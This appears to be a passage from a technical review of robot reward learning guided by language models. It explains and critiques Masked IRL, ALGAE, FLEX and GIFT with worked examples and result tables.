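Suppose the laptop is 0.2 metres along a tabletop, the robot's hand is at 0.6 and a person is at 1.0. The instruction is "stay away from the laptop", so the person's position is irrelevant. The table compares four rewards that give the same score at every point between the laptop and the person, so demonstrations in this scene cannot distinguish them. The masking loss moves the person from 1.0 to 1.3.

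| Reward | Before | After | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 minus the distance to the person | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average of the first two | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Position of the hand minus 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The second reward would add 6.3 to the masking loss over a trajectory of 21 states, before the loss is multiplied by λ. This penalty reveals the error without anyone having to move the person or give another demonstration.

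The penalty doesn't apply to the fourth reward because that reward uses only the hand's position, which is relevant. But it would still send the robot to the same end of the table even if someone moved the laptop there. The masking loss removes irrelevant inputs but can't correct a reward that misuses relevant ones, such as the Feeding reward that kept rising behind the patient's head. The simulated experiments could rule out the fourth reward because they used 20 arrangements of objects.

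For a linear reward, adding ε to input j changes the reward by |wⱼ|ε, where wⱼ is the input's weight. Since ε averages 0.5, the expected masking loss for that input is |wⱼ|/2 per state. Lasso regression uses the same kind of penalty to set weak weights to exactly zero, but here it applies only to inputs marked irrelevant. In an earlier version of the work, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu squared the change instead, which shrinks a weight but rarely makes it exactly zero.

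### One network for many instructions

Multiplying the state by the mask is the obvious alternative, but it sets every irrelevant input to zero, which is also a valid position. Under the laptop instruction, the network's input would always place the person at the origin. A single network would have to learn from the instruction whether a zero was a real position or a masked input. The robot would also need a new mask for every new instruction, and any error in the mask would directly affect the score.

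With the masking loss, the robot needs masks only during training. A pretrained language network turns the instruction into a list of numbers, from which two small networks compute a multiplier γⱼ and an offset βⱼ for each input. The reward network receives

γⱼsⱼ + βⱼ

instead of sⱼ. If γⱼ is zero, input j has no effect under that instruction, but it can still matter under another. The masking loss trains the network to make such distinctions, and the network can then apply them to instructions it has not seen.

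A wrong mask also does less damage when it sets a penalty than when it deletes inputs. If the language model mistakenly marks the laptop as irrelevant, the reward model can still learn from the demonstrations to take the laptop into account, depending on λ and on how strongly the demonstrations show the preference. Correct masks for similar instructions can help too, because all the instructions share one network.

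### Working out what "stay away" means

When an instruction is vague, GPT-5 tries to complete it before GPT-4o makes the mask. GPT-5 receives the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, each as a table of 19 numbers at 21 moments, and compares them to find what the person changed. If the shortest path passes 5 cm from the laptop and 50 cm from the person, and the demonstration passes 30 cm from the laptop and 48 cm from the person, "stay away" probably means "stay away from the laptop".

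The idea of comparing a demonstration with the robot's own choice comes from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used it to find missing features. In *Masked IRL*, GPT-5 can return two instructions if the path avoids two objects, and training uses both.

The researchers supply some of the common sense in these steps. In their prompts, they tell the models to measure distance to a person horizontally and explain how the entries of the rotation matrix relate to an upright cup. A new robot or a new kind of object would need its own explanation.

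Hwang and colleagues tested this step with six preferences, for staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. They gave GPT-5 instructions that left out either the object (as in "stay away") or the relation (as in "table"), and it recovered the full instruction 76.4% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 42% of the time, since there are three possible objects when the object is missing and two possible relations when the relation is missing.

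They also compared the masks with the correct ones. *Precision* is the share of inputs marked relevant that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant inputs that the mask includes.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Low precision lets the reward use some irrelevant inputs, as it could without a mask. Low recall is worse, because training then suppresses inputs that matter. After clarification, the masks included far fewer irrelevant inputs but missed slightly more of the relevant ones, about 12% in total.

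On new preferences, the full method with clarified instructions ranked trajectories correctly 21.4% more often than a network that received only the vague instructions. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers ran GPT-5 five times and trained on the instructions from its most accurate run.

### Results with clear instructions

The main simulated test used five features: the orientation of the mug and the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. A preference could favor, oppose or ignore each feature, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one that ignores all five. The researchers trained on 40 preferences, then briefly trained the network further on 30 new ones. They tested it on pairs of new trajectories with the objects in new places.

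The main baseline was the same network without the masking loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss. The baseline's accuracy was up to 15% lower, and it needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match *Masked IRL*, which did well with as few as five per preference. With correct masks, deleting inputs also worked well, though it needed up to a third more demonstrations.

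With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the masking loss still improved on the baseline. Hwang and colleagues think deletion removed inputs that mattered. The perfect recall for clear instructions doesn't rule this out, because it comes from the test with six simple preferences. Mug orientation, for example, depends on one particular entry of a rotation matrix, which is easier to get wrong.

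For the real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. This time the networks received no further training on the new preferences. The masking loss again led to more accurate rankings than deletion or the baseline, and its reward varied less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant inputs. The smaller variation is less impressive than it sounds, because training had penalized almost the same variation, and a reward with a smaller range would also vary less.

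The researchers then had each reward choose the best trajectory from a fixed set and measured its *regret*, the difference in true reward between that choice and the best one available. Compared with the baseline, the masking loss reduced regret by 59.4% with correct masks and by 44.8% with GPT-4o's imperfect ones. This test is closer to how a robot uses a reward than ranking random pairs is. But a fixed set of sensible trajectories gives the robot little chance to find the kind of extreme behavior that exposed flaws in the rewards in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

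The method also needs named inputs, because a language model can judge whether "laptop, x coordinate" matters but not whether pixel 40,312 does. The researchers plan to add cameras, according to MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*. They would then need a step like LGA's to find and name the objects.

### When common sense hides a preference

In the example with the laptop at one end of the table and the person at the other, training penalized a reward for depending on the person's position. If the owner also wanted the cup kept close to them, but mentioned only the laptop because the rest seemed obvious, the mask and the penalty would be the same. When the language model marks an input as irrelevant, the method treats any dependence on it as an accident of the data, even if the owner intended it in every demonstration.

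Ordinary IRL could learn such an unspoken preference from enough varied demonstrations. With the masking loss, those demonstrations also have to overcome the penalty. The experiments don't show how often they would overcome it, because the instructions in the main tests covered the features in the true reward, and the vague instructions left out a word about a single feature. A stronger language model would make fewer mistakes about rotation matrices, but it would still have to guess what the owner had not mentioned.

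The language model in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* guesses widely shared preferences well, but the researchers acknowledge that its common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones".

One remedy is to look for behavior that the mask cannot explain. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot told to throw away a can. There is a drill on the floor, which LGA removes from the image because the instruction doesn't mention it. But the person giving the demonstrations walks around the drill in one and straight across a shirt in another. Once LGA has removed the drill and the shirt, the two scenes look the same, so something the instruction left out must have caused the difference in behavior.

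The robot then asks a language model for possible causes and their probabilities. If one stands out, such as "avoid electronics", the robot adopts it. In a test, this led a real robot to avoid a laptop when it had only seen a person avoid a drill. If the probabilities are spread out, with an entropy above 1, the robot asks the person. Entropy was higher for personal matters such as a favorite food than for common preferences (p = .005). In a study with 12 people, robots that asked did better than those that relied on a guess.

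This check fails when the language model is confidently wrong. If it gives "avoid electronics" a probability of 90% and one other explanation 10%, the entropy is below 0.5 and the robot doesn't ask, even if the owner avoided the drill because it was a gift. The method also needs demonstrations both with and without the object, and an owner who always walks around the same vase provides only the first kind.

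Another option, used in *Asking Smarter Questions*, is to have the language model estimate how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. The higher the estimate, the more strongly the robot keeps that feature's weight near zero. Answers to preference queries can still change the weight, but the robot would seldom ask about a feature that the model had rated as very likely to be irrelevant.

The owner could also check the mask directly, since its 19 labelled digits are easy to translate into a sentence such as "I will pay attention to the laptop and ignore where you are". If they saw that sentence before training, they could object to it even if they hadn't thought of the preference in advance. Hwang and colleagues suggest using people's feedback to correct masks but have not tested this.

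## Features written and edited by language models

FIRL, the 2010 method that combined yes-or-no conditions into features, produced readable rewards, but an engineer had to write the conditions first. A language model can write features directly, as short programs with names such as "distance to laptop". Hwang and colleagues use language models to clarify vague instructions and to mark the inputs that a neural reward should ignore. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of named programs, a person can read the list and ask for changes in ordinary words.

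### Proposing one feature at a time

In 2024, Peng and colleagues introduced ALGAE, which alternates between adding a feature and fitting the reward. The robot starts with some demonstrations and a single feature, distance to the goal, and repeats these steps:

1. It fits the weights to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.
2. It plans the best trajectory under that reward.
3. It compares this trajectory with one of the demonstrations and stops if they are close enough.
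4. Otherwise, it gives both to GPT-4o with a description of the scene, and asks for the one feature that best explains the difference.
5. It asks GPT-4o for code that computes the feature, adds the feature to the list and returns to step 1.

If the robot's reward function has only a feature for the goal, its best path may run straight over a laptop that the demonstration avoids. GPT-4o can use the two paths to suggest distance to the laptop as a feature. The feature weights come from the demonstrations, not from GPT-4o.

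A simulated seven-joint arm carried a coffee cup, each time without one relevant feature. The researchers then moved the objects and scored the robot's new path from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible).

| Missing feature | ALGAE | GPT-4o lists all features at once | GPT-4o also sets the weights | Learning from raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
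| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance to a person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Learning from the 97 numbers of raw state did about as well as picking a path at random. GPT-4o, given no demonstrations to compare, did better but tended to list many irrelevant features. ALGAE had its clearest advantage for the laptop and almost none for distance to a person. In simpler grid worlds, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 in every test.

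The setup made the task easier in two ways. In step 3, the researchers compared trajectories using the true features, which gave ALGAE information a real robot would not have about whether any features were still missing. They also told GPT-4o that the cup was fragile and at risk of slipping, which suggests carrying it low.

ALGAE also worked on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. ALGAE's lead over GPT-4o alone was larger than in simulation, because the cluttered room contained more irrelevant objects for GPT-4o to list. The researchers limited the robot to poses in safe areas, so a badly wrong reward could not do much harm.

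### Three ways a list can be wrong

ALGAE's list can only grow. FLEX, the October 2026 method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can also rewrite features and remove them. It has one operation for each way that a list can be wrong:

| Problem | Example | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The list has no feature for the laptop | ADD writes a new feature |
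| Too specific | The robot avoids laptops but not phones | GENERALIZE rewrites the feature to cover more objects |
| Too large | The robot responds to a bowl that doesn't matter | MASK removes the feature |

Suppose a robot's list of features contains distance to the goal and closeness to a bowl. The robot carries a full cup over a laptop, and its owner types, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

The first step is ADD, in which GPT-4o judges whether the existing features cover the correction. They don't, so it proposes closeness to the laptop as a new feature, and a second request produces the code for it.

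GENERALIZE then asks GPT-4o why the person said this, and the answer might be that they want to protect electronics from liquid. For each feature on the list, GPT-4o decides whether this reason applies and, if so, which property of the object makes it apply. The laptop feature becomes closeness to electronic objects, and its new code looks up every object in the scene whose description includes the word "electronic".

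The last step, MASK, queries GPT-4o about each feature separately, because the researchers got less consistent answers when they asked about the whole list at once. In this example, MASK keeps the goal and electronics features and removes the bowl feature.

The order matters because each operation works on the output of the one before. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, there would be no laptop feature to generalize, and the feature that ADD later created would cover only laptops.

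MASK also receives the original instruction and all earlier corrections. These give it a basis for keeping anything the owner has mentioned, but not for keeping a feature the owner cares about but nobody has mentioned.

### From features to weights

FLEX uses the correction to identify which features matter and the demonstrations to set their weights. For example, suppose a direct path over the laptop has length 2 and a detour has length 3. The bowl is beside the laptop, so total closeness to each object is 2 on the direct path and 0 on the detour. The weight on length is known to be −1, and the person takes the detour 73% of the time.

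To match that figure, the detour's reward must be higher by 1. If the reward has features for both the laptop and the bowl, their weights must add up to −1. The two features have equal totals on each path, so if both weights start at zero, maximum-entropy IRL gives each −0.5. Without the bowl feature, the laptop feature gets a weight of −1. The table shows how often each reward predicts the detour when only one object is in the way.

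| Features besides length | Weights | Laptop alone | Phone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and bowl | −0.5 each | 50% | 27% |
| Laptop | −1 | 73% | 27% |
| Electronics | −1 | 73% | 73% |

MASK corrects the prediction for the laptop, and GENERALIZE extends it to the phone. More demonstrations in the original scene would do neither.

Some corrections call for changing a feature's weight. If the owner says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", FLEX ignores "even further". The list already has the right feature, so the robot would probably keep to its old path until someone gave it new demonstrations.

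### Seven scenarios and a five-step sequence

The researchers first tested FLEX in simulated grids, where a robot had to avoid dangers such as a stove and a kettle. They built seven scenarios, one for every combination of the three operations, and fitted the weights to simulated expert demonstrations. They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that starts from an exhaustive list of features and only removes them, and with a single request to GPT-4o for a complete new list.

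| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Only removing features | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

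A score of 0.59 is worse than it looks. In ALGAE's own, smaller grids, random paths scored between 0.53 and 0.62.

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so ALGAE was bound to do poorly in most of them. The single request is a fairer comparison because GPT-4o could have made all the same edits at once. The uneven scores from that request are good evidence that separate steps helped this model, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might not need them.

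In the next test, the edits accumulated. A simulated Franka arm carried a cup of coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball through five scenes, with a correction in each. The coffee sequence went roughly like this:

| Scene | Example correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl | "Go near the bowl" (a mistake by the user) | Add the bowl |
| A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
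| The bowl overlaps the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| A phone overlaps the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None that the user can see |
| The phone without the laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalize to electronics |

FLEX reached high reward after one or two corrections and maintained it on both earlier and later scenes. This suggests that it usually generalized from the laptop to electronics before anyone mentioned the phone. The other methods needed more corrections and then got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

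The fourth scene shows a weakness in learning from complaints. A robot with a feature only for laptops also avoids the phone because the two overlap, so its owner has nothing to correct until someone takes the laptop away. An owner who read the list in that scene could notice that it mentioned only laptops.

### Corrections from twelve people

Twelve people, six women and six men, then typed their own corrections. Five of them were new to robots. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the method that only removes features, working with a different one of the three objects each time. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the other methods made it move erratically.

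On average, participants rated FLEX highest on all five questionnaire scales. Its ratings were significantly higher than ALGAE's for task performance (p = .035), understanding what the person wanted (p = .006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = .047), but not for ease of use or collaboration. Compared with the method that only removes features, FLEX was rated significantly higher only for understanding (p = .031).

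The researchers also replayed the corrections offline to test whether they would work with real demonstrations. They combined each participant's sentences with expert demonstrations given on a physical Franka arm. FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, while the other methods' performance declined as before.

These results show that GPT-4o can interpret loosely worded corrections. But the experimenters chose the preference and showed participants a movement that satisfied it beside the robot's current movement. An owner at home has to work out what is wrong without such an example. No participant both corrected a robot and demonstrated the task to it, and none saw a physical arm change its behavior.

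### Treating a new object like a familiar one

FLEX rewrites a feature to cover new objects. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) instead keeps the features and weights unchanged and changes how the robot labels the objects. If the robot has learned to pack a paintbrush and now sees molding clay, GIFT can label the clay as a paintbrush in the reward function's input.

GIFT first uses GPT-4o to infer why the person packed the paintbrush. As in ALGAE, GPT-4o compares demonstrations with movements from the same scenes that the person did not choose, such as shortest paths. It then suggests three possible motives in order of likelihood, for instance "pack art supplies". In a second request, GPT-4o turns these motives into questions that group the training objects, such as whether something is an art supply. In a third, it maps every object in the new scene either to a training object or to the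 label "distractor". The robot's position and the objects' locations do not change. GIFT repeats the mapping ten times and keeps the most common answer.

The person's motive determines the mapping. Molding clay counts as a paintbrush if they want to pack art supplies, but as a distractor if they want to set aside painting supplies.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with over 50 unseen objects. They measured the win rate, which is how often the fixed reward, applied to the relabelled objects, gave the better of two trajectories a higher score. They compared GIFT with mappings based on objects' appearance, their written descriptions, or GPT-4o's judgment when it was not given a motive. GIFT's win rate was 20% higher than the next best method's for packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% higher for carrying a mug and sweeping around a spill.

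The other methods made mistakes partly because objects that resemble each other are not always relevant to the same task. Molding clay belongs with a paintbrush, but a toothbrush and a broomstick are closer to the paintbrush in name and appearance. A paper ring looks more like a diamond ring than a laptop does, though only the laptop belongs in a drawer for valuables. The methods based on appearance and descriptions still failed when the researchers let them use the correct answers to choose their similarity threshold, because no threshold can include the clay and exclude the toothbrush if the toothbrush scores higher. When GPT-4o was not given a motive, its most common mistake was calling relevant objects distractors.

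Amin and colleagues also recreated two of the tasks on a real Franka arm. In examples on the *GIFT* project page, the robot packs molding clay when it uses GIFT, but a dish scrubber, a toothbrush or a salt shaker when it uses the other three methods. When the motive changes to packing reading material, the robot using GIFT packs a notebook and ignores an art supply. The robot could choose only among a few movements that the researchers knew it could carry out, so these tests evaluate its choice of object, not the quality of its movement.

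GIFT's main weakness is in choosing how broadly to describe a motive. GPT-4o might explain the same demonstrations as packing art supplies, painting supplies or things for school, and each explanation leads to a different mapping. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to name categories instead of objects, which is wrong for someone who cares about one particular object. Amin and colleagues note that the breadth can vary unpredictably, and that GIFT has no way to decline when it is unsure. Peng and colleagues' earlier robot could ask the person when it was unsure.

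The paper includes a bound on the error from relabelling, but it gives little protection against a wrong label. For a trajectory of states s′ₜ that GIFT maps to training states sₜ, the bound is

error ≤ L × Σ (1 − K(sₜ, s′ₜ))

where K is the similarity of the two states under the motive, and L limits how fast the reward can change as similarity falls. In the experiments, GPT-4o only decides whether an object matches, so K is 1 or 0. If it wrongly matches a toothbrush to a paintbrush, K is 1 and the bound says the error is zero. The assumption behind the bound, that similar states have similar rewards, is false in exactly this case.

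Both methods also treat all matching objects alike. A phone that GIFT maps to a laptop gets the same reward weight as the laptop, even if the owner would be much less bothered by coffee on an old phone.

### Reading the name and reading the code

A list of named features and weights is easier to check than an embedding or a reward network, but only if each feature's code matches its name.

The examples in FLEX's own prompts show how the two can come apart. For the arm, the researchers give GPT-4o a sample function called "distance_to_book" to imitate. For each book, it computes

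max(0.4 − d, 0)

where d is the horizontal distance in metres. It then averages over the books and adds up the states of the trajectory. This is a closeness feature, since it is highest directly above a book. In the grid worlds, a sample function with nearly the same name really does measure distance, up to a limit of three squares. A weight of −1 therefore keeps the arm away from books and draws the grid robot towards them. Someone who read only the names and weights would misunderstand one of the two.

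The averaging can also change the robot's behavior. In the worked example, if the phone is in the way and the electronics feature has a weight of −1, the direct path has a closeness total of 2 and a reward of −2 − 2 = −4. The robot takes the detour, which has a reward of −3. If a laptop is then added at the far end of the table, the average closeness on the direct path falls to 1, its reward rises to −3, and the two paths tie. With a third device that is also far from the path, the robot would carry the coffee over the phone. A programmer could find this problem by reading the last line of the function, but most owners could not.

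Other errors would be hard even for a programmer to see. In FLEX's state, the horizontal position of the hand is in entries 88 and 89 of a long list of numbers. Code that read a different pair of entries could look just as reasonable but measure the distance from the arm's elbow instead of the hand.

Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes tests of whether generated reward code runs and returns output of the right shape and type. The elbow feature would pass these tests. A better test would run the function on invented scenes where the correct output is obvious. For example, it could add a distant laptop and check that the penalty for passing over the phone stays the same.

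In 105 trials on the grid scenarios, FLEX found that ADD produced the wrong edit in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 83% of corrections would get through all three operations without a mistake, as would about 39% of sequences of five corrections. FLEX's high scores suggest that many of the mistakes did little harm or that later corrections repaired them. The trials compared each edit with the expected one, but did not test whether the code computes the feature correctly in every scene.

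A reward can also be readable and fit all the data, yet still train a robot badly. In *GRACE* (2025), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues had a language model write a whole reward function as code from demonstrations alone. The model repeatedly revised the code after seeing states that the code had scored wrongly. In BabyAI, a set of simulated grid tasks, eight demonstrations per task were enough for the rewards to separate expert states from others perfectly. In most tasks, policies trained on these rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true ones. But in a new task about opening a matching door, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for policies trained on the true reward.

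One cause of such failures is a reward function that rewards success but not progress toward it. In a task with two doors, an agent got stuck until the language model rewrote the reward to rise steadily along the expert's path. The first version described the goal correctly, so a person checking only for that would have approved it.

### Preferences that common sense would not predict

FLEX's tests used preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and candles away from paper. Unusual preferences are not always a problem. If someone wants their coffee carried close to the laptop so they can reach it, ADD still needs only a laptop feature, and the demonstrations determine whether its weight is positive or negative.

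GENERALIZE is more vulnerable because it depends on a guess about the person's reasons. Suppose the owner says "Stay away from that vase" because it was a gift. GPT-4o may attribute the request to the vase's fragility and extend the feature to wine glasses. If the owner's demonstrations pass close to wine glasses, the fitted weight on fragile objects will shrink, and the vase will also lose some protection. The FLEX experiments did not measure how often GPT-4o misjudges personal preferences like this one.

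Some indirect evidence suggests that vision-language models resist unusual requests. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) showed ten small models pictures of household situations and asked them to choose a robot's next action, such as mopping up a spill or comforting a crying person. When a prompt asked for a value that conflicted with a model's usual choice, the models followed it only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. They often failed even when they could correctly say which value an action served.

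Han and colleagues reduced this problem by fine-tuning one of the models on such requests, which raised the share of conflicting requests it followed from 18% to 78%. The study shows that a robot may understand a request and still not act on it. But the models tested have at most about 8 billion parameters, and choosing an action is a different task from editing a list of features, so we can't tell from these results how often FLEX would make that mistake.

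### What the descriptions leave out

FLEX can generalize only through properties that someone has listed in advance. In the coffee task, the researchers described the objects like this:

| Object | Listed properties |
|---|---|
| Laptop | Rectangular, metal, electronic |
| Phone | Lightweight, metal, electronic |
| Bowl | Wooden, lightweight, round, dishware |

GPT-4o has to pick from this short list, which is much easier than deciding from scratch what a laptop and a phone have in common. If it mistakenly chose "metal" instead of "electronic", nobody could tell from this scene, because the feature would still cover the laptop and the phone and leave out the bowl. The robot's reward would stay the same until an object such as a metal spoon was added to the table.

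GIFT also receives the names of objects as text, and Amin and colleagues warn that errors in real descriptions could cause failures they have not studied. A household robot would have to produce these descriptions from its camera images. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) addresses part of this problem with a robot that uses a vision-language model to find what a person has mentioned, such as a coffee spill or an area behind caution tape, in its camera images. The robot then treats the area as forbidden, which is simpler than learning how much the person minds the robot entering it.

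Language models also have trouble with long lists of numbers. On three of four simulated walking and running robots, the code rewards of Sapora and colleagues trained policies about as well as neural-network rewards, or better. On the fourth, a humanoid with many more numbers in its state, they did worse (about 5,900 points at best, compared with 6,500). The researchers suspect the language model could not make sense of so many values as text, and expect neural networks to remain better for camera images.

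Some features are also hard to put into words. The FLEX researchers tested only slow movements of rigid objects, and expect that fast movements or soft materials such as cloth may need other kinds of input. Even for a laptop, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" doesn't specify how close is too close. The researchers chose the 40 centimetres in the sample code. An owner who is comfortable at 20 centimetres can't fix this by changing the weight, because the weight scales the penalty, not its range. A feature trace would let the owner set that distance directly.
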